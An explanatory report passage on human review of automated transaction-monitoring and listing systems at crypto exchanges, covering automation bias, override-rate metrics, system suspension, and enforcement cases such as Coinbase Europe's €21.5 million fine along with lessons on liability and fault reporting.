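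The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Reviewers may also miss suspicious transactions because they are rare, a problem that has little to do with trust in machines. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In one of Coinbase Europe's reviews, about one alert in 94 led to a report. An analyst who has just closed 90 alerts about innocent transactions may be quick to close the next one, whatever the model recommends.

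### Green's objection to human oversight

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often make decisions less accurate. He also argued that the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, since a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, and allow the agency and the supplier to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

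Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then be able to review the proposal before the agency could use the system.

Article 76 allows an exchange to automate decisions about customers if a person intervenes in some of them, but it does not require the exchange to test whether the intervention improves anything. An exchange could buy a poor model, hire reviewers who accept nearly all its output, and cite them as its safeguard.

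One reply is that people do better than Green suggests when they have independent information. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, apparently because they could see other facts about each family. Marek's analyst is in a similar position when she reads his messages about the motorcycle.

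A second reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Somebody has to be able to hear Marek's side, including facts the database doesn't record. Green could accept this and still object to treating the conversation as proof that the model works.

Green's remedy needs some adjustment for exchanges. Public review of a monitoring model would help launderers learn its weaknesses, and an exchange cannot choose not to monitor. A supervisor could review the evidence in private instead. If an exchange wants credit for human review, it should have to show that its analysts and the model together make better decisions than either does alone. This would keep the useful part of Green's proposal and help avoid discovering years later that the reviewers had approved everything.

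### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need the power to override the system's recommendations, and rejecting one should be no harder than accepting it. If an analyst can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a manager's signature and a written memo to reject it, the experiment on correcting labels suggests that she will reject fewer than she should. The exchange could ask for a short reason for either decision. It should also avoid rewarding analysts only for the number of alerts they close.

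Reviewers also need facts from outside the model. An analyst who sees only a score of 0.31 can do little except agree or guess. To review Marek's case, she needs the path of the bitcoin, the date and source of the darknet label, his account history and his answers to her questions. The supplier of the wallet score holds some of this information. According to the Electronic Money Association, the AMLA draft required enough information to question a bought model's output, but not a full technical understanding of the model. The association wanted AMLA to confirm that firms need no access to source code, model parameters or training data. That is reasonable, because a reviewer would gain nothing from the code. It would be less reasonable for a supplier to withhold its reasons for thinking a wallet belongs to a darknet market, because that is the fact in dispute.

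Privacy First listed safeguards for customers that would also improve the evidence. It wanted firms to give customers enough time to respond, phone them if the response is unsatisfactory, and use staff who know the customer's type of business. Someone who understands market stalls is less likely to treat Marek's cash as suspicious.

Warning analysts about automation bias is easy but probably does little by itself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study, warns that suppliers of high-risk systems may treat a simple notice as enough to meet their duty to make overseers aware of the bias. It also warns that people might start rejecting correct output, which at an exchange would delay more withdrawals and produce more groundless reports.

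Changing the order of work may help more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software, cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The analyst could read the evidence on Marek, record a provisional decision and only then see the model's recommendation. This takes longer and doesn't always work, since the pathologists who accepted wrong advice had also made their own judgement first.

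An exchange can measure how much a model's recommendations influence its analysts by having a second group review the same alerts without seeing the recommendations. For example, the analysts might escalate 10 of 200 alerts that the model recommended closing, while the second group escalates the same 10 and another 14. The second group may also be wrong, so a senior investigator examines the 14 without knowing what either group decided. If she would escalate 11 of them, the first group wrongly closed at least 5.5% of the 200 alerts. Some of those mistakes may be due to carelessness, but if the difference recurs with different analysts in each group, the recommendations are the likely cause.

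Seeding errors into the normal review queue tests analysts' vigilance directly. Airports do this by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners see. An exchange could add 50 invented alerts, each with a wrong recommendation. If analysts rejected 30 of those recommendations, they caught 60% of the errors, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 72%. The invented alerts should imitate mistakes that the system really makes, such as an outdated wallet label. Somebody must also remove them before an analyst reports one to the police.

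### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The easiest measure of human review is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. A rate of 2% could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The following example compares three invented exchanges, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| | Exchange A | Exchange B | Exchange C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 20 |
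| Overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Errors caught | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 184 | 134 |

Exchanges A and B have the same override rate, but B ends up with 46 times as many wrong decisions. Exchange C looks the most vigilant and catches as many errors as A, but its analysts also reject 132 correct recommendations. A supervisor who required an override rate of at least 10% would penalise A, the best of the three, and approve of C.

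Real overrides can be as poor as those at C. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The others did better, which suggests that an exchange should evaluate each analyst's overrides separately.

An exchange cannot fill in the first row of the table from its override log, because the log does not show which recommendations were wrong. Blind reviews and seeded errors provide an estimate. The log is still useful for spotting changes. If the override rate drops from 6% to 1% after the exchange doubles each analyst's workload, the drop probably does not mean the model has improved. If one analyst overrides nothing in 2,000 cases while colleagues with similar cases override 5%, a manager should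 find out why. The same applies to a listing committee that approves every coin a scanner favours.

The exchange should count overrides in each direction separately. An analyst who reopens an alert that the model marked for closure may catch a launderer, while one who closes an alert marked for escalation may spare an innocent customer. A combined override rate of 4% could consist entirely of closed alerts, in which case the reviewers would be making the monitor more lenient without anyone noticing.

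### Stopping the whole system

An override corrects one case but leaves the system running, which is not enough when a fault affects many cases at once. For example, a blockchain-analysis company might wrongly label another exchange's main wallet as a darknet market, causing the software to hold the withdrawals of 3,000 customers who received coins from it. Overriding the holds one by one, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, and new cases would keep arriving. A manager who can disable that label could release all the withdrawals the same afternoon.

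Analysts usually notice such a fault first, so they need a quick way to report it, and someone with the power to act has to be available at weekends. Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, says the Central Bank of Ireland expects "meaningful senior management oversight" of technology in this field. A senior manager who receives only a monthly override rate would have too little information to judge whether to stop a system. The AI Act's oversight article requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, but it probably doesn't cover an exchange's ordinary transaction-monitoring system.

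An exchange can set some conditions for suspension in advance. It might review 250 of the alerts that the model closed each week, which matches the monthly sample of 1,000, and suspend automatic closure whenever 13 or more of them prove justified. If 2.5% of closed alerts are normally justified, a typical week's sample contains about six, and chance alone would trigger a suspension in only about 1% of weeks. If the share rose to 10%, the sample would almost certainly trigger one. A rise to 5% would do so only about half the time in any one week, so the exchange should also watch for several weeks in a row with unusually high counts.

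The exchange's next step after stopping a system depends on the system's task. If it suspends automatic closure, staff must review another 16,200 alerts a month, which would take 5,400 more hours. The exchange therefore needs a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model that it still trusts, or temporary staff who already know the procedures. If it suspends a model that raises alerts, it must replace it with other monitoring, because the legal duty to monitor continues. If a rule that blocks wallets on a sanctions list blocks the wrong person, the exchange must correct the faulty match and keep enforcing the rest of the list.

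Suspension also does not undo decisions the system has already made. If a model wrongly closed alerts for three weeks, the exchange must find them in its log, reopen them and report any suspicious transactions the model missed. At about 3,700 automatic closures a week, that is roughly 11,000 alerts, or nearly another 3,700 hours of review.

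## Who answers when a system fails

After its address-matching rules failed, Coinbase Europe faced a much larger job than reopening 11,000 alerts. The Dublin company, which served Coinbase's customers in Europe and several other regions, took almost three years to rescreen and review the affected transactions. The fine that followed was the first enforcement outcome in Ireland's crypto sector, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). The published settlement notice is unusually detailed about who knew of the faults and when.

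### Five scenarios that missed their matches

The American company Coinbase Inc. had run monitoring for its sister company, Coinbase Europe, since November 2020. Of the 21 monitoring scenarios, the five that matched addresses were fixed rules, so the case was not mainly about machine learning.

Three configuration faults made the five scenarios overlook some matches, while the other 16 scenarios worked as designed. For example, the program missed wallet addresses containing special characters such as "&", according to Coinbase's own account, cited by Banking Dive. The faults dated from October 2020, but the Central Bank of Ireland counted missed transactions only from 23 April 2021, when Irish anti-money-laundering law began to cover Coinbase Europe. By the time Coinbase Inc. repaired the last fault a year later, the system had failed to fully monitor 30,442,437 transactions, worth about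 €176 billion and making up 31% of Coinbase Europe's transactions in that period.

When Coinbase Inc. ran the transactions through the corrected rules, it found that 184,790 of them, worth €3.6 billion, needed further review. The review led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports covering a little over €13 million, or about one euro in every 13,500 that had gone through without full monitoring. The suspected crimes included ransomware, drugs and child sexual abuse material. Coinbase Europe also closed some customers' accounts, which it should have done sooner. It filed some reports more than three years after the transaction, and the last in January 2025.

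### Who knew about the faults

| Date | Event | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2021 | Coinbase Inc. finds one fault | Coinbase Inc. |
| 8 April 2022 | An outside review finds the other two | Coinbase Inc. |
| 20 December 2022 | The Central Bank registers Coinbase Europe | Still only Coinbase Inc. |
| 6 February 2023 | Coinbase Inc. sends Coinbase Europe a document describing the problem | Staff at Coinbase Europe, who do not follow it up |
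| May 2023 | Group employees discuss the rescreening in instant messages | Senior managers at Coinbase Europe |
| 27 October 2023 | A senior manager tells the board | Coinbase Europe's directors |
| 21 November 2023 | Coinbase Europe reports the problem | The Central Bank |

Outside reviewers found two of the three faults seven months after Coinbase Inc. had repaired the one it found itself. According to The Block's *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million* (2025), Coinbase blamed three coding errors and said it fixed them within two to three weeks of discovery. The code repairs did take only 15 and 21 days, but dealing with the missed transactions took far longer. In June 2022 the group gave priority to other regulatory problems at Coinbase Inc., which delayed the rescreening until the end of August. Nobody started reviewing the results for another nine months, and the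 last reviews ended on 19 March 2025.

Coinbase Europe also had a backlog of ordinary alerts that analysts had yet to read. It had disclosed the backlog when it applied for registration, and attributed it to a surge in customers. The coding faults were worse, because the scenarios raised no alert at all. But both problems led to late reports, so the backlog could easily hide the faults. In July 2023 the board heard that the number of overdue reports was high because of the backlog. In August the company gave the Central Bank a similar explanation for its overdue alerts in an annual questionnaire. On 19 October managers told the board that they had finished filing the reports from the backlog and that this would "give the Central Bank comfort". The directors learned about the faults eight days later.

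One message in the May 2023 discussion said that the Central Bank was concerned about the timetable for the rescreening, but nobody had told the Central Bank about it. The regulator still classed the company's conduct as negligent rather than intentional or dishonest.

### How the Central Bank calculated the fine

The Central Bank started from Coinbase Europe's average annual turnover during the breach and took a percentage that reflected how serious the breach was.

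| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average annual turnover, April 2021 to December 2024 | €417,196,000 |
| 7% of turnover, for a severity of 7 out of 10 | €29,203,720 |
| A further 5% of that sum for late notification | €1,460,186 |
| Fine before discount | €30,663,906 |
| 30% discount for settling | −€9,199,172 |
| Final fine | €21,464,734 |

The Central Bank based its severity rating partly on how long the breach lasted and how far the company had departed from published guidance on regularly reviewing and testing rules, scenarios and thresholds. It gave no weight to any crimes the faults might have helped, because it could not say whether any of the reported transactions involved an offence.

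Late notification was an aggravating factor because people at Coinbase Europe should have known about the faults from February 2023, more than nine months before the company reported them. During those months, the Central Bank was following the company's progress on the wrong problem. A regulator that knows about a fault can press the company to review the riskiest transactions first.

Pinsent Masons ranked the fine as the fourth largest in the Central Bank's history. It equaled about 16 days of Coinbase Europe's 2024 turnover. The legal maximum was €48.7 million, or 10% of that turnover.

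The Irish Times' *High Court confirms Central Bank's €21.5m fine against crypto services firm* (2026) reports that the judge who confirmed Coinbase Europe's fine in January called it extremely large but not disproportionate. His approval is weak evidence that the amount was right, because the company had agreed to pay and an Irish court must confirm such a settlement unless it is manifestly disproportionate. By then Coinbase had planned to move the business to Luxembourg.

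### New York's action against Coinbase

The Central Bank traced the Irish failures to compliance problems at Coinbase Inc. that New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) had already found. A DFS examination in 2020 identified weaknesses in customer checks, transaction monitoring and sanctions screening. By late 2021, Coinbase Inc. had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts. According to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, the company hired more than 1,000 contractors to clear them but gave them too little training and had no adequate way of checking their work. Three contractors handled about 73,000 of the alerts, and more than half of their reviews failed a later quality check. Coinbase filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after discovering the activity.

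In January 2023 Coinbase Inc. agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. The superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services said the company had failed to build a compliance programme that "could keep pace with its growth", according to Mintz's *Coinbase Reaches $100 Million Settlement with NYS Department of Financial Services* (2023). The settlement also kept an independent monitor at the company for at least another year.

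The system had raised the New York alerts, but the human review failed. Even an exchange that replaced its scenarios with an excellent machine-learning model could have failed the same way if the model raised more alerts than the exchange's staff could handle.

The New York action should have served as a warning in Ireland. Coinbase Europe relied on Coinbase Inc. for its monitoring but did not know about DFS's concerns. In February 2022, another Irish company in the group gave the Central Bank limited details of the New York action. The Central Bank asked to be told of any effect on Ireland, but it received nothing more until DFS published the settlement eleven months later.

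### Missing data and loose thresholds at other firms

JPMorgan's 2024 penalties are the largest recent ones for missing surveillance data. JPMorgan is a bank, but some of the missing data came from an exchange. OCC (2024) found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues, and fined it $250 million. A $98 million Federal Reserve penalty brought the March total to $348 million, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance* (2024). In May the derivatives regulator added $200 million but credited the bank with $100 million of what it had paid the others, so JPMorgan paid $448 million altogether.

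From 2014 to 2021, JPMorgan's surveillance missed billions of order messages on one American derivatives exchange, most of them from three algorithmic trading firms (CFTC, 2024). The bank reconciled some of its surveillance data every quarter, but it exempted data that came directly from exchanges because staff assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The exchange's data may have been fine, but the bank had not configured some of the feeds properly. An exchange could make the same assumption about its own trading system, which is the original source of its order data.

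In another case, Metro Bank paid £16.7 million in 2024 over its faulty data feed. The monitoring system rejected transactions from the day a customer opened an account until somebody updated the account's record. FCA (2024) found that the fault left 46.5 million transactions on some 166,000 accounts unmonitored over about three years. Hickman & Rose sees a recurring problem with the data that British banks feed into their monitoring systems.

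In June 2024 Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a British broker, introduced a new order system without checking that the trades reached its surveillance software, and for four months they did not. The FCA puts the value of the assets behind the missed trades at about $3.05 billion. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the number of trades rose by 45% while the number of alerts fell by 42%. Alerts per trade had therefore dropped by 60%, but the monthly reports to the board did not compare alert volumes over time, so the directors could not see the drop.

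Connecting the missing data only partly solved Dinosaur's problem. Its insider-dealing scenario looked back only seven days from a news report, and in early 2025 it missed a client who made £3.36 million by buying before reports of a possible sale. The regulator spotted the trades itself. The broker paid £338,000, about a tenth of the client's profit, and closed the business line involved.

Software at Block, the payments company behind Cash App, raised an alert on a bitcoin transaction only if the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked the payment only above 10%, as Comsure reports. If a wallet had received $1 million, $9,000 of it from terrorist sources would have raised no alert, and $90,000 would have raised an alert without stopping the payment. New York objected that Block had no risk-based analysis to justify a threshold above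 zero, though it did not insist on zero. Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025) calls the blocking threshold the regulator's most striking allegation. Block's backlog also grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to BankersOnline.

| Firm | Kind of firm | What failed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Europe, 2025 | Crypto exchange | Address-matching code | €21.5 million |
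| Coinbase Inc., 2023 | Crypto exchange | Customer checks and alert review | $50 million |
| JPMorgan, 2024 | Bank | Data feeds for trade surveillance | $448 million |
| Metro Bank, 2024 | Bank | Data feed for transaction monitoring | £16.7 million |
| Block, 2025 | Payments company that sells bitcoin | Thresholds and alert review | $40 million |
| Dinosaur, 2026 | Broker | Data feed and look-back period | £338,000 |

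### Why no model features in these cases

None of these penalties concerned a machine-learning model or a listing algorithm, and neither has any other well-known penalty against an exchange. Smaller cases could have gone unnoticed, because settlements often describe the software only briefly. The nearest examples come from other kinds of business. In July 2025 Earnest, an American student lender, paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included failing to test its AI lending models for unfair results.

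One reason may be delay. Coinbase was fined in November 2025 for faults that dated from October 2020. The penalty for a serious flaw in a model that an exchange adopted in 2025 might not come until 2030.

A model's failure is also harder to prove than a scenario's. If a suspect address is on the list and the scenario raised no alert, the scenario failed. But a model that gives a launderer a low score may still be working as intended, since even a good model misses some cases and the law sets no minimum recall. A regulator would probably focus on what the exchange did to test the model. If nobody had checked the data feed or sampled transactions that scored below the threshold, the duties that Coinbase Europe breached would apply in much the same way.

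A listing model is even less likely to lead to a penalty, because refusing an asset usually breaks no rule. A rejected company would also have trouble suing in the United States, where courts have given stock exchanges immunity from private damages claims over their regulatory decisions, including delisting. But in 2013 a federal judge refused to extend this immunity to claims that Nasdaq had negligently designed and tested the software that failed during Facebook's first day of trading. A company rejected by a faulty model would rely on that ruling, and the exchange would reply that the claim was really about a listing decision. No court appears to have decided whether the immunity covers claims over a faulty listing model.

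### Outsourced systems and their suppliers

The Central Bank punished Coinbase Europe because the company remained responsible for the monitoring it had outsourced, even though it had not known about the faults for most of the period. The bank took no action against the company that did the monitoring, which had known about them. Transferring liability along with the work would be worse, even if this outcome seems unfair, because an exchange could then escape its duties by hiring a company that no local regulator supervises. Coinbase Europe was also at fault because it lacked the controls to oversee the outsourced work properly.

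An exchange also answers for a system it buys from an outside supplier. Block used two blockchain-analysis suppliers, and New York penalised Block for its settings. That was fair, because the customer normally chooses the threshold. The case for penalising an exchange is weaker if the supplier's labels are wrong and the exchange had no practical way to find out. The exchange could try to recover its loss under the contract, but suppliers often cap their liability, sometimes at a year's fees. Under that cap, an exchange that pays €500,000 a year for wallet scores could recover at most €500,000 of a €21 million fine.

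From July 2027 the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also forbid exchanges from outsourcing some decisions, including the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. Approving a rule-based scenario is straightforward because the exchange can read it. With a supplier's machine-learning model, the exchange will presumably have to approve the signals, the threshold and the test results, so it will need a supplier willing to disclose them.

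Regulators seldom oversee suppliers directly. The EU's digital resilience law, DORA, lets European supervisors oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance, but the first list, from November 2025, mostly contained cloud, telecoms and data companies. For most suppliers of monitoring models, the contract with the exchange matters more. It should require the supplier to report any fault within days, even if both companies belong to the same group. If Coinbase Inc. had been under such a duty and respected it, its Dublin affiliate would have learned of the fault in 2021.

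### When managers answer in person

The settlement with Coinbase Europe names no individual. Senior managers knew about the faults in May 2023 but did not tell the board until late October. A rule that made one of them personally answerable for monitoring would have given that person a strong reason to speak sooner. In a similar case, New York reached a $48.5 million settlement in August 2025 with a crypto trust company that, among other failings, had not passed warning signs on to senior managers and its board, according to Orrick's *NYDFS announces $48.5M settlement over anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025).

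Under the UK's regime for senior managers, a manager is liable for a failure only if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The clearest precedent for outsourced systems comes from banking. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking supervisor, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. Another company in TSB's group had managed the move, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure that company was ready. Britain's recognised investment exchanges have been outside this regime, so a manager in charge of a stock exchange's surveillance system has faced less risk of a personal penalty than a counterpart at a bank.

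Regulators can also act against directors under other powers. A 2022 case against Sigma Broking, a British broker that had failed to report 97 suspicious trades, led to fines and bans for three former directors, according to The Payments Association's *FCA fines brokerage firm for transaction reporting failures*. In the United States, Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, served four months in prison in 2024 for failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, not for a technical fault that his staff had overlooked. President Trump pardoned him the following year.

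New York's monitoring rule requires the board or a senior officer to certify the system every year. From July 2027, EU exchanges will have to make one member of their management body responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance. These rules should help senior managers learn of faults sooner. They could also make a manager reluctant to approve a new model, because a widely used old system is easier to defend than a better but unfamiliar one.

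### Whether it pays to report a fault

Coinbase Europe's fine was €21.5 million after the settlement discount. If the company had reported promptly, the same calculation would have produced a fine of €20.4 million. Late notification therefore added about €1 million, less than the company's average daily turnover in 2024. On those two figures alone, a company that found a fault would save money on average by keeping quiet unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 95%.

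A deliberate cover-up would cost more than negligence, because the regulator could impose the maximum fine, refuse a discount and question the company's licence. But even at the full €48.7 million, silence would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was below 42%. The threat to the licence and to the managers therefore has to provide most of the deterrence. A much larger increase in the fine for late notification, or a generous reduction for early notification, would help.

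JPMorgan's case shows that early disclosure does not prevent a large penalty. The bank discovered its surveillance gaps in 2021 and promptly told its regulators, according to *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million* by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented it. It still paid $448 million. The regulators might have asked for more if it had stayed silent, but they published no figure for comparison. Cooperation may also have helped the bank in March 2026, when the national bank regulator ended its two-year order without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

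### Whether penalties discourage better models

A better model can create legal trouble for an exchange. Suppose an exchange tests a new model on last year's transactions and finds 500 suspicious ones that the old scenarios missed and that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The exchange now has to investigate them and file late reports on those where its suspicions hold up, and it has given its regulator evidence that the old system was poor.

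Regulators also penalize firms almost entirely for failing to catch or report suspicious activity. In every case in the table, the regulator complained of activity that the firm had missed, reviewed badly or reported late, and no firm was penalized for delaying innocent customers. If a model closes 16,000 alerts a month, the exchange saves money and its customers face fewer delays, but every suspicious transaction among those alerts could count against the exchange. The cautious choice is to keep the old scenarios and hire more analysts, even if the model would catch more crime.

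American regulators have tried to address the first of these worries. In December 2018 five federal agencies, including the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, encouraged banks to experiment with new monitoring tools. They said that a failed pilot would not in itself lead to criticism, and that if an AI system found suspicious activity that a bank's existing process had missed, they would not automatically assume that the process was deficient. An exchange in the example above would want similar assurances. But the statement addressed only banks, and it still allowed regulators to conclude that a process was deficient. New York, which has brought many of the crypto cases, did not sign it.

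Under the EU's AI Act, a company that tests a system in an official sandbox, a supervised trial under an agreed plan, cannot be fined for breaching the Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. An exchange testing a new monitor would therefore need its anti-money-laundering supervisor in the sandbox as well to be protected from fines under anti-money-laundering law. In Britain, the FCA helps firms test AI in live use, but they must still follow its rules.

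Coinbase, JPMorgan, Metro and Dinosaur all got into trouble over ordinary work, such as connecting data, testing code and reading alerts, so their cases give little support to the idea that regulators punish ambition. An exchange needs to do this work whichever system it uses, and one that does it well has much less to fear from a new model. The fear may still be real, because a compliance manager who reads about a €21 million fine may not study its cause.

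The way a regulator structures a penalty can also help. New York required Coinbase to spend half of its $100 million settlement on compliance, under a plan that DFS had to approve. The state could claim any money left after 24 months. The crypto trust company that settled in 2025 had to invest $22 million on similar terms. An exchange could use this money to build and test a better model, provided the regulator accepts the model as an improvement and does not only count analysts.
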